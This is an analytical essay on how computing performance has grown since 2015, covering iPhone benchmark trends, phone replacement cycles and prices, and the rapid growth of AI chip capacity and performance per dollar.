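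The timing of the slowdown depends on the test. Between 2015 and 2025, the single-core score grew 17 percent a year on Geekbench 4 and 5 but 20 percent on Geekbench 6, perhaps because old phones with little memory do worse on the newest version. The results differ more for single generations. The A13 chip of 2019 was 13 percent faster than its predecessor on Geekbench 4, and 36 percent faster on Geekbench 6, according to Notebookcheck's *2025 vs 2015 iPhone*. Fast growth lasted about two years longer on Geekbench 6. Growth after 2019 was much slower than before on both the older and newer tests, and neither shows a slowdown in 2015.

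Observers declared the end of fast growth several times, usually after one weak chip. In September 2014, after the A8's small gain, Arment (2014) wrote in *iPhone Geekbench scores by CPU* that "the party might be ending" for phone processors, as it had for PCs. The A9 arrived a year later with the largest gain in the table. Bennett also dated the plateau to the iPhone 6, which had the A8, although he was writing about more than speed. In April 2016, Low End Mac wrote in *iPhone History* that the A9's gain was substantial but that the big leaps in processing power were over, although the next chip turned out to be 39 percent faster.

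The third claim came in September 2021 in SemiAnalysis' *Apple CPU Gains Grind To A Halt And The Future Looks Dim*. It measured a 7.7 percent gain for the A15, all of which a higher clock speed could explain, and attributed the slowdown to Apple engineers leaving for two startups. It predicted that the next chip would also disappoint, and the A16 did have the smallest percentage gain in the table. But in the five years since the A15, the top iPhone's core has become 1.9 times as fast, a gain of about 14 percent a year. As with Intel's stall, a cause inside one company would be a poor basis for predicting the whole field's progress.

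The A20 Pro's gain calls for similar caution, because it could be the start of faster growth or a single good year. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max Benchmarks Reveal Speed of A20 Pro* (2026) reports a single-core gain of 21 to 23 percent from early results, which it labels Geekbench 7 although the scores match Geekbench 6. EveryMac's later averages give 25 percent on Geekbench 6 and 26 percent on Geekbench 7. This is the largest gain since 2016 on Geekbench 4's scale, and it came with a new manufacturing process and 50 percent more memory bandwidth.

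### Long averages that hide the change

The best-known chart of the slowdown in iPhone performance gains comes from the analyst Ben Bajarin, who plotted single-core gains from the A7 to the A15. 9to5Mac's *iPhone performance shows diminishing returns, but still impressive progress* describes the yearly percentage gains as trending downward from the A9 onward. In *iPhone 13 and Apple Silicon*, Bajarin (2021) argued that yearly gains matter little to ordinary owners because the vast majority replace their phones every three to four years. He put the average gain over four years at 133 percent, so a new phone was 2.3 times as fast as a four-year-old one.

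That average combines very different periods. Calculated from the Geekbench 4 series, the four-year gains are:

| Old phone and its replacement | Gain in single-core speed |
|---|---|
| 2013 to 2017 | 219% |
| 2014 to 2018 | 225% |
| 2015 to 2019 | 122% |
| 2016 to 2020 | 90% |
| 2017 to 2021 | 77% |
| 2020 to 2024 | 54% |
| 2021 to 2025 | 55% |
| 2022 to 2026 | 78% |

The first five rows, which cover Bajarin's years, average 147 percent, close to his figure. But by the time he published it, the gain for someone replacing a four-year-old phone was already well below that average. Bajarin put it at 80 to 91 percent for people upgrading in 2021, which 9to5Mac rounded up to a doubling. People who bought an iPhone 13 Pro that year and replaced it after four years got a core only about one and a half times as fast.

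The Japanese site PC Watch produced a longer series of iPhone benchmark scores, which TechRadar's *Next-gen iPhone CPU could be 500x more powerful* summarizes. In it, iPhone processors became 384.9 times as fast between 2007 and 2024, or about 40 percent faster each year. The scores TechRadar quotes are too high for a single core and match the all-core test, so the increase includes the effect of going from one core to six. PC Watch also had to estimate scores for the oldest phones, which can't run modern versions of Geekbench.

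Growth was faster than the 40 percent average before 2021 and slower afterwards. According to TechRadar, the all-core score rose from about 5,700 in 2021 to above 8,500 in 2024, or about 14 percent a year. To reach the total of 385, growth in the preceding fourteen years must have averaged nearly 50 percent a year. TechRadar suggested that the iPhone 17 Pro could take the total past 500 in 2025. That would have required a 30 percent gain in one year, but EveryMac's averages show a gain of about 20 percent. The iPhone 18 Pro passed 500 in 2026.

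A Reddit user's comparison of the iPhones of 2015 and 2025, reported by Notebookcheck, overstates the gains because of an arithmetic error. The user set the score of the newest phone, the iPhone 17, at 100 percent, which put the iPhone 6s at about 17 percent on the single-core test. The iPhone 17 was therefore about 5.88 times as fast (100 ÷ 17), or 488 percent faster, but Notebookcheck reports this as "588% better". The other percentages have the same error and are only approximate, because they were calculated from rounded numbers.

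| Newer phone compared with the iPhone 6s | Reported gain | Actual ratio | Corrected gain | Ratio from EveryMac's averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17, single-core | 588% | 5.9 | 488% | 6.0 |
| iPhone 17, all cores | 1,000% | 10 | 900% | 10.7 |
| iPhone 17, graphics | 1,250% | 12.5 | 1,150% | |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, single-core | 625% | 6.3 | 525% | 6.3 |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, all cores | 1,111% | 11.1 | 1,011% | 11.3 |
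| iPhone 17 Pro Max, graphics | 1,667% | 16.7 | 1,567% | |

The last column uses the base iPhone 17's scores from EveryMac's *All Current iPhone Benchmarks* (2026). It uses the 17 Pro's scores in place of the Pro Max's, and the 6s Plus's in place of the 6s's. On these figures, the base iPhone's single-core speed grew about 20 percent a year for a decade, its all-core speed about 27 percent, and its graphics speed about 29 percent. As on desktops, work that can be split among many arithmetic units sped up more than work that runs on one core.

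### Catching up with desktop chips

Phone performance grew quickly at first because designers could copy solutions from desktop chips. The first iPhone's processor ran at 412 megahertz in 2007, when desktop chips had been running above 3 gigahertz for several years. Simple phone cores executed instructions in order, so one instruction waiting for data held up everything behind it. Phone designers raised the clock speed, added cores and adopted the desktop technique of running later instructions while earlier ones wait.

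Halpern, Zhu and Reddi, in *Mobile CPU's Rise to Power*, measured ten leading phone processors released over seven years and documented this transfer. Halpern's thesis, *Bridging the gap between mobile CPU design and user satisfaction via crowdsourcing*, concludes that the borrowed techniques made phones much faster but also brought the excessive power use previously seen in desktops. A phone has a small battery, and without a fan it reaches its heat limit at far lower power than a desktop does.

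*Apple Announces The Apple Silicon M1* (Frumusanu, 2020) compares Apple's phone chips with the best PC processors on SPEC's 2006 benchmark set. Apple's chips became 2.98 times as fast between the A9 of late 2015 and the A14 of 2020, a gain of 24 percent a year, while Intel's best single-thread performance rose by about 28 percent, or 5 percent a year. The A14 beat Intel's best chip and was slower only than AMD's newest chips, although the whole phone used about 5 watts and the AMD processor alone used 49. These results support the Geekbench series, which shows growth of 21 percent a year over the same five years.

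Intel's stall made the catch-up look quicker. If Intel had kept improving by 12 percent a year, as the SPECint record did from 2011 to 2015, its best chip of 2020 would have been nearly 40 percent faster than it was. The A14 would then have been about a quarter slower than Intel's best chip instead of slightly faster.

If borrowed designs drove the early growth, gains in work per cycle should have shrunk once phone cores matched desktop cores. Dividing each Geekbench 4 score by the chip's clock speed gives a rough test:

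| Period | Growth in clock speed per year | Growth in score per cycle per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2019 | 13% | 12% |
| 2019–2026 | 9% | 5% |

Growth in work per cycle fell by more than half, while clock speed kept rising fairly quickly. AnandTech's *Dominating Mobile Performance* noted the change in 2020, when the A14 did only about 5 percent more work per cycle than the A13, a smaller gain than in earlier generations. The catch-up explanation predicts this pattern. It also suggests a limit on future growth, because phones have nearly caught up with desktops in clock speed. The A20 Pro runs at 4.9 gigahertz, and the fastest Intel chips in Hennessy and Patterson's record reached 5.1.

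Apple's priorities are another part of the explanation. The A15 had 15 billion transistors, up from 11.8 billion, and SemiAnalysis found that Apple had used most of the increase outside the CPU. Graphics became about 50 percent faster. The Neural Engine, a block of circuits for running AI models, went from 11 to 15.8 trillion operations a second. Using more of the added transistors for the CPU might have raised the single-core score further, though a larger core would also have produced more heat.

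### Android phones

Comparing Android phones with iPhones at two dates gives a rough idea of how fast Android phones improved. In 2016, the iPhone 7 beat its main Android rivals on both Geekbench's single-core and multi-core scores. By 2026, a Xiaomi phone with MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 chip matched the iPhone 17 Pro Max on the multi-core score, with 10,042 to 10,017 in Notebookcheck's tests. EveryMac's average multi-core scores for the top iPhones rose 8.4-fold between 2016 and 2025, or 27 percent a year. The fastest Android chips started behind and caught up, so their scores must have grown at least as quickly.

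Android chips still trail Apple's in single-core speed. In September 2026, Notebookcheck found that Apple's A20 Pro was about 28 percent faster than Xiaomi's Xring O3 on a single core, while the Xring O3 was about 14 percent faster with all cores running. A 28 percent lead is about a year and a half of growth at the iPhone's average rate since 2015. These comparisons can't show when any slowdown in Android chips began, but they make it unlikely that Android phones stopped getting faster around 2015 while iPhones kept improving.

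### Sales and replacement

Market researchers counted about 1 billion smartphones shipped worldwide in 2013, nearly 1.5 billion in 2016 and fewer than 1.2 billion in 2023. Shipments peaked in 2016, the year the A10 made the iPhone's core 39 percent faster, so the later decline does not by itself show that phones had stopped improving enough to be worth replacing.

iPhone sales did not follow processor speed in fiscal 2015 and 2016. Apple sold 169 million iPhones in the fiscal year ending in September 2014, 231 million the next year and 212 million the year after. The 37 percent rise in fiscal 2015 came with the iPhone 6, whose core was only 13 percent faster than its predecessor's. Sales then fell 8 percent in the year of the 6s, even though its core was 66 percent faster than the 6's. The iPhone 6 was the first with a large screen, and Low End Mac doubted that most buyers knew it was barely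 faster than the 5s. Many people who wanted a big iPhone had already bought one when the 6s came out.

Saturation alone can stop sales from growing. Suppose a billion people own phones and replace them every two and a half years, while 200 million others buy their first phone each year. Makers sell 600 million phones a year. Once everyone who wants a phone has one, sales fall to 400 million, even if owners replace their phones as often as before. If owners then keep their phones for three and a half years, sales fall to about 290 million.

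The iPhone's early growth could not have continued for long. Apple's marketing chief, Phil Schiller, testified in a lawsuit that each new generation sold about as many phones as all earlier generations combined, a pattern that Fortune (2015) calls Schiller's Law. This means total sales double with each generation. Apple sold its billionth iPhone in 2016. If this pattern had continued, with a new generation every two years, Apple would have sold its eight billionth by 2022, one for every person alive.

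Owners also began to keep their phones longer. Fortune published an estimate that 62 percent of the 475 million iPhones in use in May 2015 were models Apple had introduced in the previous 20 months. By 2021, according to Bajarin, people typically replaced their phones every three to four years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a market with many first-time buyers will have newer phones on average, but the trend toward keeping phones longer is still fairly clear.

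Changes in how Americans paid for phones encouraged people to keep them longer. Between 2013 and 2016 the large American carriers dropped the two-year contracts that had hidden most of a phone's price in the monthly bill. Customers on those contracts who kept a phone for a third year usually went on paying the same bill and gave up the discount on a new one. After the change, the phone payments ended once the phone was paid off, so keeping it saved money.

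Batteries show how much durability matters. In late 2017, users discovered that Apple's software slowed down iPhones with worn batteries, and that a new battery restored their speed. John Poole of Primate Labs, which makes Geekbench, used about 120,000 scores from the iPhone 6s and 7 to show how speed was related to battery age. Some owners who thought their phones had become obsolete only needed a new battery. Apple cut the price of a replacement in 2018, and in January 2019 chief executive Tim Cook named cheap battery replacements and smaller carrier subsidies among the reasons fewer people than expected had bought new iPhones. Cook had an obvious motive not to blame the phones, but both explanations fit the timing.

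Slower technical progress probably lengthened replacement cycles after about 2018. Bajarin found that most people replace a phone when it feels old and slow, and a phone ages more slowly when new ones improve less. In 2013, AnandTech's *The iPhone 5s Review* said the three-year-old iPhone 4 felt "incredibly slow" with Apple's latest software. The newest model was then almost ten times as fast. In 2024, a three-year-old iPhone 13 Pro was only about a quarter slower than the newest model.

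If people replaced their phones whenever a new one was twice as fast, the replacement cycle would have been 2.2 years at the 2013–2015 growth rate and 5.7 years at the 2018–2024 rate. Actual cycles seem to have lengthened less. People also replace phones for reasons that don't depend on processor speed, such as losing or breaking the old one or wanting a better camera.

### Quality-adjusted prices

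Economists' measures of phone progress cover more than the processor. In *Getting Smart About Phones*, Aizcorbe, Byrne and Sichel (2019) built a "hedonic" price index for smartphones in the United States. This method uses the prices of many models to estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, then uses those estimates to separate price changes from improvements in quality. A combined index for smartphones and simpler phones fell 17 percent a year between 2010 and 2018, although the average price people paid stayed fairly flat. The quality buyers got for each dollar therefore rose about 20 percent a year. The Federal Reserve (2019) compared this decline to that of personal computer prices in the late 1990s, when PCs were improving very quickly.

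The average covers the years before and after 2015, so the pace may have changed between the two periods. Sherwood News reported that smartphones in the US consumer price index were 12 percent cheaper in April 2026 than a year earlier. That corresponds to about 14 percent more quality per dollar, which is lower than the earlier rate but comes from a different index and a single year.

List prices have changed much less. The iPhone 6s started at $649 in 2015 and the iPhone 17 at $799 in 2025, an increase of 23 percent, according to Notebookcheck. Inflation over the decade was higher, so the real price of a standard new iPhone fell slightly while its processor core became about six times as fast. The basic model's price therefore can't explain why people kept their phones longer, though more expensive Pro models and the end of subsidies may have raised what many of them paid.

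### Features that benchmark scores miss

A CPU score does not measure the camera, screen or battery, which people may value more than speed. It also does not measure storage, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks used in an argument about AI forecasts. The iPhone 18 Pro adds a camera with a variable aperture, and Apple claims that the Pro Max plays video for up to six hours longer than the previous one. The phone also has two 16-core Neural Engines and a modem that uses 15 percent less energy than an earlier Apple design, according to Apple (2026). None of these features raises its single-core score, so a phone can improve more than its CPU score suggests. Bajarin thought that owners would notice the new features most.

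The scores can also exaggerate progress, because much of what people do on a phone doesn't depend on the processor. AnandTech's review of the iPhone 5s included a browser test that relied less on the CPU. The 5s was 1.83 times as fast as the iPhone 4 on that test, compared with about 12 times as fast on Geekbench. Someone loading a web page may be waiting for the network, so a faster processor shortens only part of the wait.

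Short tests also miss the effect of heat. A phone can run at full speed for a few seconds but has to slow down when it gets hot, so it may not keep up its tested speed through a long game. For its 2018 article *SPEC2006 Performance*, AnandTech ran tests that took an hour or two and cooled the phones with a fan, which owners don't have in normal use. Better cooling can therefore improve a phone without changing its peak score. Apple claims up to 40 percent better sustained performance for the iPhone 18 Pro, which has a redesigned cooling system, but only up to 20 percent more CPU speed.

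Even large gains in processor speed can be hard to notice. In 2013, when the iPhone 5s was about twice as fast as the iPhone 5, a 9to5Mac reviewer wrote that the increase would "not be very noticeable for minor tasks". In 2026, an iPhone owner who had never played games on one made much the same comment under MacRumors' report on the A20 Pro. People said that new phones felt no faster both when speed doubled in a year and when it grew by a quarter, so such complaints are poor evidence of when processor progress slowed.

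## The growth of AI computing since 2015

The slowdown in laptops and phones did not extend to AI chips, which are GPUs and similar processors designed or sold for training and running AI models. Since 2022, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. On a logarithmic scale, better performance per dollar accounts for only about a third of this growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Still, the speed of a single AI chip has grown about four times as fast as that of the best CPUs, because AI needs arithmetic that thousands of circuits can do at once.

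Epoch AI publishes the main estimates. They measure different things over different periods, so they need care when combined.

| Measure | Growth per year | 90 percent interval | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train frontier language models | 5 times | 4 to 6 | Since 2020 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | 3.3 times | 2.7 to 4.1 | Since 2022 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | | Since 2024 |
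| Speed per chip, 16-bit arithmetic | 36% | | Since 2016 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 49% | 36% to 66% | 2023–2025 |

### Computation used to train models

Frontier language models are the most advanced systems of the kind used in chatbots. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train them has grown fivefold each year, for a total increase of about 10,000 times since 2020.

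AI companies seldom publish how many operations they used to train a model, so researchers estimate it. They can work from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from, or they can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reached and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 990 trillion operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, do about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶. The trend is less certain after early 2025, because companies have released little information about their largest models since then.

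Most of the increase came from larger budgets. The cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year, so each dollar must have bought about 1.4 times as much computation as it did the year before (5 ÷ 3.5). That is close to the growth in chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates from separate data.

Training computation can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while, because the leading companies can take a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's triples, they will use about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the supply.

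### Worldwide capacity

Epoch AI estimates the supply by using company revenue, chip prices and analysts' reports to work out how many chips each designer sold. It then converts them into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip can do per second at its peak, so a chip that can do twice as many as an H100 counts as two.

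According to Epoch AI's data, Nvidia sold about 226,000 A100 chips in the second quarter of 2022, each with 0.32 times the computing capacity of an H100, or 71,000 H100-equivalents in total. In the third quarter of 2025 it sold about 541,000 B300 chips, each with 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, or 1.37 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia sold 2.4 times as many chips, with 19 times the combined capacity. Buyers paid 8.6 times as much for them, so capacity per dollar rose only 2.2-fold in just over three years.

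The estimate of 3.3-fold growth comes from a line fitted to quarterly sales since 2022. That period includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and sales grew about sixfold. Since 2024, growth has been only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a similar figure in November 2026: capacity had grown 2.6-fold over one year. The slower rate better describes current growth. AI computing has therefore also slowed, though from a much higher rate than CPUs ever reached.

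Some data suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that this change was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

The total stock of AI chips grew faster than annual sales in 2025. By the end of that year, chip designers had sold an estimated 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times the total a year earlier, while sales in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024. The stock can grow faster than sales for a time after a surge. If the stock was 6.7 million at the end of 2024, companies bought 13.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If they buy 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million, or 2.7 times its size a year earlier. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the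 stock will gradually slow to the same rate.

Epoch AI's series start in 2022 for Nvidia, in late 2022 for Google and in 2024 for the other designers, which then supplied less than a tenth of the total. For earlier years, the best available figure is Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019. Capacity was therefore already growing much faster than CPU speed before ChatGPT's release.

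All these estimates count chips that companies have sold, including some that had not yet been installed. They also use peak speeds, which real programs don't reach and which can understate improvement. While capacity measured at peak speed grew 2.6-fold in a year, the amount of work that chips could do running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI.

### Why AI could use so many circuits

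A neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, spends most of its time multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each requires a million separate sums. No sum depends on the result of another, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can work on thousands of sums at once. An AI chip also needs very little of the searching and guessing that a CPU core does to find instructions it can run together, so designers can use more of the chip's area and power for arithmetic.

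AI companies can also spread the work over many chips. In training, each chip can process a different part of the data, and the chips then combine their results before the next step. Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100 chips.

Amdahl's law still limits the speedup from adding chips. If a thousandth of the work had to run serially, even 100,000 chips would speed up the job only about 990 times. A speedup of 50,000 with that many chips would require a serial share of about one part in 100,000. Training has serial parts, since each step depends on the one before it and the chips need time to exchange results. But AI companies have mostly used extra chips to train larger models on more data, rather than to finish the same job sooner. As the model grows, the divisible work usually grows much faster than the serial work, so the serial share shrinks.

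Heat, which had stopped CPU clock speeds from rising, was less of an obstacle too, because a data center can cool much hotter chips than a desktop or phone can. Nvidia's A100 draws up to 400 watts and the B300 up to 1,400. The B300 is eight times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic but only about 2.3 times as fast per watt, so part of the increase in speed per chip comes from using more power.

### Speed per chip and shorter numbers

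Rahman (2024) estimated in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of machine learning chips grew 36 percent a year. Rahman based this estimate on the peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic in chip makers' data sheets, and found a similar trend for 32-bit arithmetic. The 36 percent rate is four times the 9 percent a year that Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis give for the fastest CPUs since 2015. Both rates are per chip, but Rahman's measures arithmetic done in parallel, so it doesn't show how fast an AI chip would run an ordinary program.

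Growth was even faster for companies that changed how their programs store numbers. Neural networks work despite small errors, so AI developers have gradually moved from 32 bits per number to 16, 8 and sometimes 4. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and take less time to move to and from memory. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. Chip designers have also added "tensor cores", circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step.

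The table shows Epoch AI's data on the peak speeds of five Nvidia chips, in trillions of operations per second. The 32-bit column leaves out tensor cores, while the other columns give speeds for the fastest circuits on each chip.

| Chip | Year | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 9.3 | 19 | |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 120 | |
| A100 | 2020 | 20 | 310 | 620 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 2,000 |
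| B200 | 2024 | 62 | 2,200 | 4,500 |

Between the P100 and the B200, ordinary 32-bit speed rose 6.7-fold, or 27 percent a year. The fastest 16-bit speed rose about 116-fold, or 82 percent a year. Much of the difference came from the V100, Nvidia's first chip with tensor cores, which raised 16-bit speed sixfold in a year. Rahman's figure of 36 percent leaves out most of this gain because he treats tensor cores and shorter formats as additional improvements.

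Epoch AI finds that, on average across the AI chips it tracks, tensor cores with 16-bit numbers are about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit circuits, and 8-bit whole numbers are about 13 times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that since shorter formats and tensor cores appeared, they have accounted for about half of the total improvement in speed per chip. Some chips gained more. Epoch AI puts the H100's 8-bit speed at 59 times its 32-bit speed, but the speeds in Epoch AI's table give a ratio of 30.

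A second estimate attributes a smaller share of the growth to number formats and tensor cores. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts growth in raw speed per chip at about 60 percent a year since 2015. Dividing 1.6 by Rahman's 1.36 leaves about 18 percent a year for these changes, or a third of the total on a logarithmic scale. They contributed a lot by either estimate, but the gains from shorter numbers cannot continue for much longer. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which by the rough rule increase speed about eightfold, and Epoch AI sees little or no room below 4 bits. In 2020, Bergal suspected that the fast progress in low-precision arithmetic was partly a one-time gain. She seems to have been right, although the progress continued for several years after her data ended.

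Memory speed is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory bandwidth grows 19 percent a year, doubling about every four years. If a chip's arithmetic speeds up by 36 percent a year and its memory by only 19 percent, the chip will spend more and more of its time waiting for data, unless programmers find ways to reuse the data already on it.

### Performance per dollar

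Buyers care more about the cost of computation than about the speed of one chip. The H100 cost six times as much at its release as the P100 had in 2016, but Epoch AI estimates that it does 17 times as much computation per dollar. That estimate compares the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed. With both chips at 16 bits, the H100 is about 52 times as fast as the P100 and does about 9 times as much computation per dollar.

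Epoch AI's estimate of 49 percent a year corrects for this. Epoch AI scores each chip by multiplying its operations per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 100 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,600, as does one that does 200 on 8-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers therefore raises the score only if it more than doubles the chip's speed. Epoch AI then divides the total score of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. Chips that sold well therefore count for more, whereas Epoch AI's earlier regression on GPU prices up to 2021 gave every model the same weight.

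The correction does not fully work for Nvidia's GB300, which accounted for more than half of spending in the last quarter of 2025. The GB300 scores 2.3 times as much per dollar as an H100. In Epoch AI's sales data, a B300, which has the same kind of GPU, counts as 2.5 H100s and costs $43,000. An H100 costs $26,000, so the B300 does only 1.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar. The two ratios probably differ because the new chip is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the correction allows for only a doubling. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed lowers growth in performance per dollar from 49 to about 40 percent a year.

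Progress was also very uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, while the H100 dominated sales, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Three years that include one such jump are too few to establish a long-term trend. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, or grown 32 percent a year. The lower end of the 90 percent interval for 2023 to 2025 is 36 percent, slightly above the long-term rate, so progress may have sped up, but the evidence is weak.

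Prices for Google's and Amazon's chips add some uncertainty, because those companies mostly used their own chips or rented them out. Epoch AI counts what the companies paid their manufacturing partners, which leaves out the profit an outside buyer would pay for, so these chips look cheap compared with Nvidia's. A shift toward them would raise measured performance per dollar even if no chip improved.

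### More spending or better chips

Capacity equals spending times performance per dollar. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending must grow 3.3 ÷ 1.49 = 2.2-fold. The effects multiply, so the difference between them widens quickly:

| | Per year, since 2022 | Over three years | Per year, since 2024 | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips alone | 1.49 times | 3.3 times | 1.49 times | 3.3 times |
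| More spending alone | 2.2 times | 11 times | 1.7 times | 4.7 times |
| Both | 3.3 times | 36 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |

If buyers had kept their spending constant, three years of better chips would have raised quarterly sales of capacity 3.3-fold instead of 36-fold. Growth has been slower since 2024, and spending still contributes more to it than better chips do, but by a smaller margin. The 1.7 in the table also agrees with independent data on the large cloud companies, whose capital spending has been growing about 70 percent a year.

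The table combines growth rates from different periods. The 3.3 covers 2022 onward, and the 1.49 starts in 2023 and ends in 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly spending data allow a direct comparison for the same years:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips, in billions of 2025 dollars | 39 | 120 | 196 |
| Growth in spending | | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Growth in performance per dollar | | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
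| Growth in performance bought | | 3.8 times | 3.1 times |

Spending accounted for almost all the growth in 2024, when most buyers were still getting H100s. In 2025, better chips contributed slightly more than spending, but if the GB300 is counted at its 8-bit speed, performance per dollar rose 1.7-fold and total performance rose 2.7-fold, so the two instead contributed about equally. Over both years, spending accounted for about two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale. As spending surged, Nvidia's revenue from computing chips and systems rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI.

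Growth in AI computing has so far depended more on spending than on progress in chips, and that will be hard to sustain. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3 percent of US GDP. Another three years of 70 percent growth would take it to almost $5 trillion, or about 15 percent of today's GDP. That seems possible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster. If spending levels off, sales of new capacity will grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, somewhere between 30 and 50 percent a year.

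### When a specialized chip pays

The slowdown in CPUs may have helped cause the shift to AI chips. Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, and Svenja Spanuth made this argument before the AI boom, in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2018). A company that designs a chip for one kind of work gets a large one-time jump in speed, but the general-purpose processors it could have bought instead keep improving. If they improve quickly, they soon catch up and the money spent on the design is wasted. Thompson and Spanuth reasoned that slower progress in general-purpose processors makes the specialized chip's lead last longer, so more companies will find it worth paying for.

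The length of the lead follows from the growth rates. If a specialized chip does s times as much per dollar as a general one, and general chips improve by a fraction g each year, they catch up after

T = log s / log(1 + g) years.

According to Thompson and Spanuth, the performance per dollar of general processors improved by 48 percent a year between 2000 and 2004, but has improved by less than 10 percent a year since 2008. General processors improving at 48 percent a year would match a chip twice as fast in 1.8 years, while at 8 percent they would take nine years.

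A longer lead lowers the number of chips a company has to make. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company makes a thousand or a million. Suppose the design costs $100 million. Spread over a million chips, that adds $100 to the cost of each, and over 81,000 chips it adds about $1,200. A user would hardly pay $1,200 extra for a lead of less than two years, but might for a lead of nine. Thompson's model gives these break-even numbers:

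| Speed advantage | Lead at 48% a year | Chips needed | Lead at 8% a year | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 years | 1,000,000 | 9 years | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 5.9 years | 167,000 | 30 years | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 12 years | 83,000 | 60 years | 15,000 |

The leads are calculated from the formula. Those that run to decades are only illustrative, since nobody uses a chip for that long. The slowdown makes the most difference to chips with a small speed advantage. It cuts the number needed by a factor of twelve for a chip that is twice as fast, but by a factor of less than six for one that is a hundred times as fast.

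Thompson and Spanuth compare computers with electric motors. In the 1910s, Hamilton-Beach sold a motor for $11.50 that could drive several household appliances, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. A universal motor made sense while motors were expensive. But its performance per dollar did not improve fast enough for one design to suit everything from a fan to a blender, so manufacturers began building a different motor into each appliance. General-purpose processors avoided being replaced by specialized designs in this way for decades because they improved quickly.

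The model's result depends on when general processors slowed down and by how much. Coyle and Hampton found a later slowdown than Thompson and Spanuth. In their main regression, the cost of integer throughput fell 22 percent a year from 2005 to 2015 and 11 percent a year afterward. A general chip would catch up with a specialized chip twice as fast in 2.8 years at the first rate and in about six years at the second. On these figures, the case for specialized chips became much stronger around 2015, not in 2008. Google's first TPU, a chip designed for neural networks, dates from 2015. It could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while Nvidia's M40, released the same year, could do 6.8 trillion 32-bit operations a second.

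The timing fits Thompson and Spanuth's argument, but neural networks gave companies a strong reason to switch to specialized chips even without a slowdown. Neural network arithmetic is highly parallel, so a specialized chip can easily be ten times as fast as a CPU. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, such a chip would pay off at 167,000 units even if general processors were still improving 48 percent a year. Nvidia sold more than three times that many B300s in one quarter of 2025. Researchers also didn't have to pay for a new design at first, because GPUs already existed and gamers had paid for most of their development.

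The slowdown therefore probably mattered most in the early years, when demand was small. A company that needed 50,000 chips with a tenfold advantage over general processors could justify designing its own if general processors improved 8 percent a year, but not if they improved 48 percent. Thompson and Spanuth attribute the shift to specialized chips to both the slowdown and the success of neural networks. Sales are now so large that the success of neural networks would be enough to sustain AI chips without the slowdown.

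### What happened to general processors

Thompson and Spanuth also predicted that specialization would make the slowdown worse. Sales of each generation of general processors had always paid for the next. If the users who need the most speed move to specialized chips, general processors bring in less money and improve more slowly, which leads more users to switch. Computing would then split into a "fast lane" for tasks that have specialized chips and a "slow lane" for everything else.

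The gap between specialized chips and general processors is real, but the predicted further slowdown in general processors has not clearly happened. The record SPECint score grew faster after 2018 than in the three years before, and iPhone processor cores kept improving. One possible reason is that TSMC makes both AI chips and processors for phones and PCs, so money from AI helps pay for manufacturing processes that all of them can use.

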